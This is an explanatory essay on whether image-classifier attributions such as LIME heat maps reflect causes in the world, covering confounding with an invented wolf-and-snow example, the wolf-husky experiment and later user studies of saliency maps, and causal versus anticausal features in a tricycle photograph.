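# Causal signals in images, and whether image-classifier attributions reflect causes in the world

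## What does "cause" mean for a picture and for a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "wolf" and "husky". The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. An attribution scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to that answer, and software often draws these scores as a heat map over the picture. People read such maps as explanations, for example that the classifier answered "wolf" because of a particular patch. This is a causal claim about the program, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about wolves. Researchers in both computer vision and statistics study whether an attribution supports either claim, and whether photographs hold any information about causes at all.

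### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in all. The simplest classifier, described in a lecture by Johnson (2022), calculates a score for each label by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the products, plus a constant. In Johnson's four-pixel example, the pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the weights for one label are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The products are 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0, so the label's score is −97.9 plus the constant. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled images.

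Modern classifiers stack many such steps, with operations between them that are not simple sums. Numbers in the later layers often respond to something a person would recognise, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, and researchers call these features. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) uses an 18-layer network to turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 feature scores, and a second network to turn those into scores for 20 categories of object. The paper uses "feature" to mean a property of the scene, and the score only indicates that the property is present. People use the word for both the property and the score, which is a problem only when the question is about causes.

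In the four-pixel example, the products are already an attribution: they split the score among the pixels and attribute the low total mostly to the second. This split implicitly compares the picture with a black one, in which every pixel is 0. If the comparison is instead with a uniform grey, in which every pixel is 128, the contributions become −14.4, −51.5, −10.4 and −252, and the fourth pixel dominates. Both calculations are correct, but they use different comparison pictures. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as dividing the credit for one prediction among the inputs, and argue that every method for doing so depends on choices like this, whether or not its users report them.

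### Seeing snow and making snow

A barometer predicts the weather well, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses this example to distinguish prediction from causation. One thing causes another if setting the first from outside would change the second. This is called an intervention, and it fixes one variable at a chosen value while leaving all the other mechanisms as they are.

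A structural causal model makes this exact. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some independent random noise. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, compare it to a computer program that generates data line by line from a random seed. To intervene is to replace one line with a constant and run the program again. Here is an invented model with three lines:

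1. Climate: cold or mild, by the toss of a fair coin.
2. Animal: a wolf with probability 0.8 if the climate is cold and 0.2 if it is mild; otherwise a husky.
3. Snow: on the ground with probability 0.9 if the climate is cold and 0.1 if it is mild.

Neither the line for the animal nor the line for snow includes the other variable. Suppose a photographer takes 200 pictures in this world and the counts match the probabilities exactly.

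| Climate | Ground | Wolves | Huskies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Snow | 72 | 18 |
| Cold | Bare | 8 | 2 |
| Mild | Snow | 2 | 8 |
| Mild | Bare | 18 | 72 |

A wolf appears in 74 of the 100 pictures with snow and in 26 of the 100 without. Someone who sees snow in a picture should therefore put the probability of a wolf at 74%.

Now suppose a crew with snow cannons covers the ground at every site before the photographer arrives. This replaces line 3 with "snow: always" and leaves line 2 unchanged. The cold sites still yield 80 wolves and the mild sites 20, which makes 100 wolves in 200 pictures, or 50%. Clearing the snow from every site would also give 50%, so snow has no effect on wolves in this world, although it is good evidence of them. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(wolf | snow) = 0.74 while P(wolf | do(snow)) = 0.50.

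The two numbers differ because climate is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together though neither causes the other. If the photographer recorded the climate at each site, we can correct for it without using the snow cannons. Among pictures with snow, wolves make up 80% in cold places (72 of 90) and 20% in mild ones (2 of 10). Weighting each figure by how common its climate is gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same answer as the intervention. Statisticians call this adjusting for the confounder, and it works only if they know which variables to adjust for and have measured them. This is hard to do for photographs. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, argue that in most cases one cannot hope to account for all the confounders between the things in a scene and the resulting image.

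Without the record of climate, the counts cannot show whether snow affects which animal appears. Imagine another world in which a coin decides whether it snows, and the snow itself attracts wolves, so that a wolf turns up with probability 0.74 on snow and 0.26 on bare ground. A photographer there would record the same 74 wolves and 26 huskies on snow, and 26 wolves and 74 huskies on bare ground. But in that world the snow cannons would raise the share of wolves to 74%. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation fits a direct cause and a confounder equally well, and that evidence from interventions can tell them apart. Hardt and Recht give an example with the same causal structure as the original snow example, in which exercise prevents both overweight and heart disease. In their invented population,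 a third of overweight people have heart disease, compared with a sixth of everyone, and making the whole population overweight would leave the overall rate at a sixth.

The link between snow and wolves in the table is also a spurious correlation, a term with more than one use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the statistician's definition as a correlation that is not causal and arises by chance or through a third variable. They reviewed 65 papers on machine learning and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by its effect on a model, for instance whether it still held on new data or whether a person would have used it. A correlation can be spurious by the statistician's definition and still be useful to a model. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the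 night are correlated only because both follow the moon, but a program could still predict tides from moonlight quite well.

People who build classifiers worry about links between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "wolf" if it shows snow and "husky" if it does not. It is right on 148 of the photographer's 200 pictures, or 74%. But it would label every dog photographed at a snowy sled-dog race a wolf.

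### Three questions that share the word "causal"

That classifier adds a fourth line to the model: the answer is "wolf" if the picture contains snow. If we paint snow into all 200 pictures, it answers "wolf" 200 times, so snow in the picture is a cause of the classifier's answer. By the same intervention test, snow on the ground is not a cause of the animal. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different variables and mechanisms. A person who calls part of an image "causal" may mean any of three different things: that it changes the model's answer, that it changes something else in the scene, or that it made somebody give the image its label.

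Anyone with access to an image classifier can test what changes its answer by feeding it altered inputs and reading the new scores. Goyal and colleagues draw a chain from the things in a scene to the image, and from the image to the model's output. Researchers know the last link because they have the program, but for natural photographs they mostly cannot access the process by which the world produced the image. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) likewise treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, and add that we learn nothing from this about causes "in the real world outside the computer". They use separate symbols for an object's true property and the number entered into the program, because someone can change the number without changing the object.

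Attributions do not necessarily report such a test. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes attribution methods as essentially studying the causal effect of features on a model's output, whereas Sarpong and Commey hold that most of them compute associations. Which description fits depends largely on what a method puts in place of the inputs it leaves out, as Janzing and colleagues explain. Suppose a second classifier ignores the ground and gives a score of 1 to every wolf and 0 to every husky. Its average score over the 200 pictures is 0.50. To explain its score for a wolf on snow, one common method reveals the two facts, animal and ground, in each possible order and averages what each adds, which gives its Shapley value. If the method fills in the unknown animal from other pictures with snow, then revealing the snow first raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.74,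 and revealing it second adds nothing. Snow therefore receives a credit of 0.12, though the classifier never uses it. If the method fills in the animal from all 200 pictures, whatever the ground, snow receives 0. Janzing and colleagues argue for filling in from all the pictures, because that corresponds to intervening on the inputs, whereas filling in from the snow pictures corresponds to observing snow.

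**What changes the scene?** Experiments on the scene in a photograph are usually impossible. The snow fell before the photo was taken, and painting it out changes the image file but not the ground, the climate or the animal. Chalupka and colleagues define manipulating an image as changing its pixels without affecting the world that produced them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues black out parts of photographs in their experiment, but warn that this is not an intervention on the scene. In their sense of cause, a bridge causes the presence of a car crossing it, because the car would not be there without the bridge, whereas the bridge would still stand without the car.

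Testing a claim like that would require removing actual bridges. An experiment with snow is at least conceivable. A researcher could toss a coin at each site to decide whether to cover the ground with snow, so that climate no longer influences where the snow is, and then count the wolves. Nobody can randomize the scenes in photographs that people have already taken for other reasons.

**What made a person give the image its label?** The answer depends on how people assembled the collection. Much of the field trains and compares classifiers on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that ImageNet's original annotators confirmed or rejected a single label that the collectors had proposed for each image, rather than naming what they saw. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that this label typically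 came from the search query that had retrieved the picture, not from any property of the picture itself. They re-annotated ImageNet's validation images, judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, and found that a third of the images needed more than one label. One "Saharan horned viper" was actually a sidewinder, a near-identical snake, and the team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

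When images are collected through a search engine, the search terms are among the causes of their labels, and the background of an image can be too. Suppose a search for "wolf" returns a photo of a husky on snow, and a hurried annotator confirms the label because of the snow. The snow has then caused the label "wolf", although it did not make the animal a wolf. In medicine, the label may come from a biopsy, in which case changing the X-ray image would not have changed the label.

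Researchers have disagreed about whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with a conversation about this between two fictional students. One recalls causality researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's view that a handwritten digit is the effect of the number the writer had in mind. The other replies that people produce labels by looking at pixels, so the pixels come first. Each is right, but they seem to be talking about different variables, the first about the number the writer intended and the second about the label an annotator later wrote down.

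Most of the confusion comes from treating an explanation of the model's answer as an explanation of the world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* gives the example of a program that predicts a person's risk of stroke from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. Suppose its figure of 15% is exactly right for people with those characteristics, and an attribution assigns +0.2 to exercise habits. It would still be foolish to plan a change of habits around that number, because exercising differently would also alter body mass, and the program learned only which characteristics go together with strokes, not what happens when somebody changes one. The attribution may still describe the program accurately. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that practitioners often want causal insight into how their data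 arose, which methods for interpreting models do not generally provide. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, allows that these methods could suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment.

Research on attribution methods and on causal discovery both bear on this question. Researchers who design attribution methods try to measure which parts of an input affected a trained model's output. In causal discovery, the aim is to infer from recorded data which variable is the cause and which is the effect, often without the chance to run an experiment.

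## What did the wolf and husky experiment show?

The snow, wolves and huskies in the invented photographs above come from a real experiment, which researchers still cite as a standard case of an attribution exposing a bad classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced an attribution method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They showed its output to 27 graduate students to test whether it helped them notice that a classifier depended on snow, and it probably did. It is harder to tell whether attributions help people find a flaw they don't already suspect, and the later evidence is mostly discouraging.

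### How LIME explains one answer

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier, only the ability to feed it images and read the scores. To explain the score for one label on one image, the program:

1. cuts the image into patches of similar, neighbouring pixels;
2. makes many copies of the image and paints a random subset of the patches grey in each;
3. runs the classifier on every copy and records its score for the label;
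4. rates each copy by its closeness to the original, so that copies with little hidden count for more;
5. fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible;
6. shows the user the patches with the largest weights in that formula.

The formula is a constant plus a weight for each visible patch. Write f(z) for the classifier's score on a copy z, and g(z′) for the formula's prediction, where z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible. The program searches for the g that minimises

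L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

L is the sum of the squared errors over all the copies, each multiplied by the copy's closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls off. Ω is a complexity penalty, which Ribeiro and colleagues make infinite for any formula with more than K nonzero weights, so the formula can use at most K patches. Trying every set of K patches would take too long, so the program first picks K of them with lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

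Suppose a photograph has three patches: the animal, the snow and some trees. Each patch can be shown or hidden, which gives eight combinations, so we can list them all instead of sampling. The scores below are invented, and closeness halves with each hidden patch.

| Animal | Snow | Trees | Score for "wolf" | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.92 | 1 |
| grey | visible | visible | 0.88 | 0.5 |
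| visible | visible | grey | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| grey | visible | grey | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| visible | grey | visible | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| grey | grey | visible | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| visible | grey | grey | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| grey | grey | grey | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Revealing the snow raises the score by 0.72, 0.64, 0.74 or 0.66, depending on what else is visible. In this example the fitted weight for snow is 0.70, the average of those four numbers with the closer copies counting more. The trees get 0.03 and the animal 0.01. If K is 1, the program keeps only the snow, and the formula becomes 0.20, plus 0.70 if the snow is visible. The result is always within 0.04 of the classifier's score. The user sees the patch of snow, with the rest of the picture greyed out.

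Hiding patches and recording the new score is an intervention on the classifier's input, so the 0.70 is evidence about a cause of the model's answer, with grey patches as the comparison. But the table would be the same whether or not the animal was really a wolf. The formula also applies only to this image and close variants of it, which is what "local" means in the method's name, so a patch that matters here may not matter in another picture.

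Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they already knew. The classifiers labeled product reviews as positive or negative using at most ten words from each review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. Images are harder to explain, partly because an explanation made of patches cannot express everything a classifier might depend on. The researchers give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a label that the presence or absence of any particular patch would not explain.

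### Twenty-seven students and a rigged classifier

The researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They passed these through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and took the features from one of its early layers. They used those features to train a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

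The students had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first saw ten of the classifier's predictions with no explanation. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent, and the majority judgment was used.

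| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The attribution was right about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues had good evidence for this independent of LIME, because they had built the dependence on snow into the training set and then observed it on the 60 images. The students distrusted the classifier for using snow because they already knew that wolves also stand on bare ground and that putting a husky on snow does not turn it into a wolf. If the labels had been "ski slope" and "beach" and LIME had marked the same white patch, the students would presumably have trusted the classifier more after seeing the explanation. LIME cannot distinguish the two cases because it only queries the classifier.

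Students could recognise the cue without rejecting the model. After seeing the explanations, 25 of the 27 students named the background and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one student did both.

Ribeiro and colleagues say of their wolf and husky classifier, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally", but later papers sometimes describe the experiment as though LIME had found a flaw in an ordinary classifier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list the wolf and the snow among popular examples of spurious correlations that are common across datasets, without mentioning that this one was planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, write that LIME showed an Inception model's reliance on a snowy background,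 but Inception supplied only the features, and the classifier on top had learned from 20 pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers rely on backgrounds, which would require tests on classifiers that were not made bad on purpose.

The same paper also describes a flaw that nobody planted, in a text classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", a message-header word that appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. On web pages about religion from other sources, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Online workers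 with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both versions side by side and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. This is stronger evidence of practical use than the snow example, because other researchers had published classifiers with this kind of flaw without noticing it. The workers' task was still easier than auditing a single classifier, because they had a better version for comparison.

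### Would any heat map have worked?

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but the lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. The students answered the same questions twice about the same ten pictures, and a second look alone might have changed some of their answers. Twelve had already named the background before seeing any explanation, and all ten predictions fitted the snow rule. Perhaps any overlay that drew attention to the background would have helped, even one unrelated to the classifier.

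Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 242 online participants and a new classifier of huskies and wolves that again depended on the background. They measured prediction rather than trust. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then tried to predict its answers on seven new images without any explanation. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so knowing what a wolf looks like did not help. One group saw only the images and answers, and six groups also saw heat maps, each from a different attribution method. An eighth group saw a false explanation, a map of the visually striking parts of each image, computed without the classifier.

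After the third round, participants without a map predicted 62.9% of the classifier's answers, and those with the false map predicted 61.4%. Participants with maps from Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions, predicted 84.1%. The figure was 78.1% for occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the score changes, and 78.0% for SmoothGrad. For these three methods, the improvement over no map was statistically significant. LIME was not among the six methods tested, so this isn't a strict replication. But it largely answers the worry about the missing control by showing that a map helps people understand a snow-dependent classifier when it reflects the classifier, but not when it merely looks like an explanation.

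The benefit disappeared when Colin and colleagues tested an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, using two labels it often confused, kit fox and red fox. Another 241 people took part, scoring 58.8% in the last round without a heat map and between 54.1% and 62.6% with the six methods, none of which improved scores significantly. The researchers suggest that a heat map shows where the relevant pixels are, but people must still work out what about them matters. A highlighted patch of snow needs no further interpretation, whereas a highlighted ear could matter for its shape, size or colour, and both kinds of fox have ears. In line with this, the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike.

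### Flaws that people do not already suspect

Snow is easy to recognise as a flaw once someone points it out. Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when users don't know what to look for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and showed them classifiers of dog breeds. Some classifiers were sound, and others depended on a cue the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers warned one group that such cues were possible and gave the other no warning. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

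With no explanation, the flawed classifiers got a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad heat maps, both groups gave the flawed classifiers a median of 3 and the sound ones a median of 4, so the maps may have made people somewhat warier of the flawed ones. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led the unwarned group to reject a flawed classifier. The rating of the flawed classifiers fell to 2 only when people were both warned and given TCAV, a method that measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept specified in advance.

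*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But its scores measure the explanations themselves, and people can miss a signal that an explanation contains.

Some flaws are nearly impossible to see in a heat map, because the map can only mark what is in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to depend on an artificial red patch in its training images, and that mistook a sheep for a cow in a test image without the patch. A Grad-CAM map of the test image could not reveal the patch. The patch showed up when the researchers traced the mistake to the most influential training image and marked the pixels in it that mattered.

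Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, shows the same problem with cats and dogs. When half of the cat pictures in the training data had a watermark, the classifier often mistook cats without one for dogs, and very few of the saliency maps for those pictures highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. Another model in the article relied on the animal's colour. Its maps highlighted the face and body, as a good classifier's would, so they could make a user more confident in a bad model.

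Among the experiment's ten pictures, the classifier mislabeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The explanation could mark the snow in the husky picture, but the wolf was mislabeled because snow was missing, so there was no patch of snow to mark.

Heat maps have also done poorly in more recent experiments on flaws less obvious than snow. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained a fair face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased models on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people each made 32 comparisons between heat maps from a fair and a biased model. When the biased model had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants favoured the fair model in 52.8% of comparisons, which is not significantly different from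 chance. When it had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their confidence did not reliably track which model was fair. The flaw was a gap in the training data, and it is hard to think of a region of a face that a heat map could highlight to show it.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Attributions were used in 37 of them. Across all types of explanation, 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured trust reported an increase. Greater trust can be harmful when a model is wrong, but only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model had got wrong. Two found a benefit (both used explanations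 designed to counter over-reliance), two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

In one of the better studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and when the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main analysis because its explanations were designed by hand. Heat maps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Much of this research concerns single wrong answers rather than a systematic flaw like the classifier's reliance on snow, but clinicians who cannot spot a wrong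 answer with a map seem unlikely to diagnose a systematic flaw with one.

Expert knowledge does not always protect users either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which deliberately biased models made clinicians' diagnoses considerably worse. The explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which are comparable to the snow in the wolf and husky experiment. Although the clinicians were well placed to recognise these features as irrelevant, the explanations did not help them recover from the decline.

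*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a result more favourable to heat maps. In the study, 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with the help of a model. Written explanations made them rely on the model too much, and adding heat maps to the text reduced this overreliance. The comparison is with text alone, so the maps may only have undone some of the harm the text caused.

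## In a photograph of a tricycle, what is a cause and what is an effect?

Most of the students who saw LIME mark the snow distrusted the classifier. Suppose instead that a photograph shows a child riding a tricycle along a pavement on a sunny afternoon. A classifier labels it "tricycle", and the heat map marks the three wheels. Most people would find this reassuring, since a tricycle has three wheels by definition, whereas a wolf need not be standing on snow.

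If the heat map is accurate, hiding the wheels would lower the score for "tricycle", so the wheels in the picture are a cause of the classifier's answer. This does not mean that wheels cause tricycles. The same classifier might label a picture of three loose wheels "tricycle", but placing three wheels on a pavement does not create a tricycle. Anyone who wants to know how the wheels, the pavement, the child and the shadow relate to the tricycle has to study the street itself rather than the classifier.

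### What would disappear?

The contents of the scene can be sorted with the test that Lopez-Paz and colleagues apply to a bridge and a car, which is to imagine removing one thing and ask what else would disappear. Without the tricycle, its shadow would disappear but the pavement would remain, so the shadow is an effect of the tricycle. Without the pavement, the tricycle would have nothing to stand on and probably nobody would have brought it there, so the pavement is a cause of the tricycle's presence, though not the only one. Lopez-Paz and colleagues likewise classify the asphalt under a car as a cause and the car's shadow as an effect.

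It is harder to say whether the child is a cause or an effect, because the answer depends on when we imagine removing the child. If the child vanished as the shutter opened, the tricycle would still be on the pavement, but if the child had stayed indoors all afternoon, it would probably be in the garage. The photograph is also consistent with the child having come outside only because there was a tricycle to ride, or with a parent having brought out both, which would make the parent a confounder.

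Lopez-Paz and colleagues deal with such cases by counting over many scenes. They start from a dispositional theory of causation, in which things cause others by exercising their powers. A bridge has the power to support a car, but doesn't exercise it on a car passing underneath. For two categories of object, A and B, they define C(A, B) as the number of images in which the B objects would disappear if someone removed the A objects. A causes the presence of B if C(A, B) is sufficiently greater than C(B, A).

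Suppose that in 100 photographs of children with tricycles, the tricycle would be missing without the child in 70, and the child would be missing without the tricycle in 20. By this definition, children cause the presence of tricycles. This describes the collection as a whole, and the reverse may hold in any one picture. The definition also doesn't specify how much greater the first count must be to be "sufficiently" greater. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can get these counts from the photographs, because they depend on scenes that never happened. Lopez-Paz and colleagues therefore looked for an indirect statistical trace of them. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes causal dispositions as a more primitive idea than intervention, but suggests that they may be the only way to proceed when little is known in advance.

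The test distinguishes causal features from anticausal ones. A causal feature, such as the pavement, is something in the scene that causes the object to be there. An anticausal feature, such as the tricycle's shadow, is there because the object is. Lopez-Paz and colleagues adapted these terms from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which applies them to whole prediction problems. Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, while anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effect, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Schölkopf and colleagues consider anticausal prediction ubiquitous in machine learning, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise observes that classifiers more often use effects to predict a cause than the reverse.

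A classifier that relies on the tricycle's shadow works backwards from effect to cause, from the dark pixels to the shadow and from the shadow to the tricycle. One that relies on the pavement also starts backwards, from the grey pixels to the pavement, but then works forwards from cause to effect, from the pavement to what people ride on it. The two heat maps would look much the same, with a bright patch on the ground near the tricycle.

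Lopez-Paz and colleagues call a feature an object feature if it responds mostly to pixels inside the box drawn around the object, and a context feature if it responds mostly to pixels outside. The pavement and most of the shadow lie outside the tricycle's box, so both are context features, although the pavement is a cause and the shadow is an effect.

### Are wheels an effect of the tricycle?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues count parts as effects. In one of their main examples, the presence of cars causes the presence of wheels. They expect anticausal features to lie mostly inside the box because many of them are parts of the object. The removal test gives this some support, since the tricycle's wheels leave with it when someone rolls it away.

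The reverse test is less clear. A car standing on bricks without its wheels is still a car, so removing the wheels doesn't remove the car, and the two counts differ in the direction that Lopez-Paz and colleagues want. It is harder to say whether a frame with pedals and no wheels is still a tricycle. In 100 photographs that each show one tricycle and no other wheeled object, removing the tricycles removes the wheels in all 100. Removing the wheels removes the tricycle in none of them if the bare frame counts as a tricycle, and in all 100 if it does not. In the second case the counts are equal, so by the definition neither causes the other. Unlike with shadows, then, whether tricycles cause wheels depends partly on how we use the word "tricycle".

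The order is reversed in the factory, where workers bolt finished wheels to a frame and a shortage of wheels would stop production. In that sense, wheels help to cause tricycles. Lopez-Paz and colleagues can still be right, because they are asking why there are wheels in this particular scene, not how the tricycle came to exist.

Many philosophers would say that a wheel is neither a cause nor an effect of the tricycle it belongs to. On their view, the wheel helps to constitute the tricycle, whereas a cause and its effect must be separate things, as a tricycle and its shadow are. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, has proposed a test for whether a part is "constitutively relevant" to something the whole does. Changing what the part does must change what the whole does, and vice versa. Jamming a wheel stops the tricycle from rolling, and setting the tricycle rolling turns the wheel.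 Craver takes this two-way dependence as a sign of constitution rather than causation, since causes do not normally depend on their effects.

The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter have objected that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts. Someone who pushes the tricycle also moves its wheels, so the push does not isolate the whole's effect on them.

The same difficulty arises in structural causal models. Goyal and colleagues write down a model in which a set of concepts, each present or absent, jointly produce an image:

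(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

Here I is the image, the Cs are the concepts, and the two ε terms are independent noise. The function h generates all the concepts together, and g turns them into pixels. Goyal and colleagues point out that intervening on C₀ assumes we can change one concept while keeping the others the same. This assumption might fail if, for example, two concepts are mutually exclusive.

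A film crew could remove a tricycle's shadow by lighting the street from every side, and the tricycle would remain. It is hard to separate a tricycle from its wheels in the same way. If C₀ is "tricycle" and C₁ is "three wheels", then setting C₀ to present and C₁ to absent may not describe any possible scene. The equation "if there is a tricycle, there are three wheels" looks like a mechanism but is closer to a definition.

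Calling wheels an effect seems acceptable as shorthand for "present because the object is present". This shorthand describes the direction of dependence in a scene and is useful for statistics on a collection of photographs. However, a tricycle does not produce its wheels in the way it produces its shadow. Whether parts count as effects also matters for interpreting the 2017 photo experiment, because its hypothesis about where anticausal features lie depends heavily on counting them as effects.

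### Does the image cause the label?

The direction of causation between a picture and its label is also disputed, as in the earlier conversation between two fictional students. The handwritten digit example comes from Schölkopf and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues extend it to photographs, where the objects, background, lighting and camera all cause the pixels.

The student who puts the pixels before the label adds that several people often label the same image, in order to make the result nearly deterministic. For the tricycle, both arrows fit on one chain:

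tricycle on the street → pixels → annotator → written label

The two ends of the causal chain behave differently when a classifier is used in a new place, so it matters which end "the label" refers to.

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how common the cause is. If tricycles become rarer, each one still looks the same in photographs. Write Y for the class and X for the image. When Y causes X, the stable quantity is P(X | Y), the probability of an image given the class. A classifier needs the reverse, P(Y | X), which by Bayes' rule is

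P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

This changes whenever P(Y) changes. Suppose some photographs are so blurred that they show only whether a vehicle has three wheels. Three wheels are visible in 90% of the pictures of tricycles and 10% of the pictures of pushchairs. One set of pictures comes from a toy catalogue and another from a busy street.

| | Tricycles | Pushchairs | Tricycles with three visible wheels | Pushchairs with three visible wheels | Share of three-wheeled pictures that show a tricycle |
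|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Street | 20 | 180 | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Tricycles look the same in the catalogue as on the street, and so do pushchairs, but an object with three visible wheels is much less likely to be a tricycle on the street. Someone who trained a classifier on the catalogue would have to correct it for the proportions of tricycles and pushchairs on the street, and could use Bayes' rule to do so if those proportions were known.

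Now suppose an annotator labels the blurred pictures and writes "tricycle" whenever three wheels are visible. The probability of that label, given three visible wheels, is 100% both in the catalogue and on the street. A classifier trained on these labels would agree with the annotator perfectly in both places, but it would also copy the annotator's mistakes and mislabel half of the three-wheeled vehicles on the street. So the student who puts the pixels first is right that labels written from them can be stable across settings, but a classifier can predict those labels reliably and still be poor at identifying tricycles.

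In a sharp photograph that shows the pedals, the difference mostly disappears. If no pushchair could have produced the picture, the probability of a tricycle is 100% however rare tricycles are, and a careful annotator will write "tricycle". Much of everyday photo classification is probably close to this. The causal direction matters more when the image leaves the label in doubt, as with an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy.

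A classifier can fail even when the relation between pixels and labels is stable. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on limited data may learn a simple rule that fits common images well and rare ones badly. One trained on toy catalogues, for example, could fail on photographs of muddy tricycles in the rain, even though annotators would label them easily.

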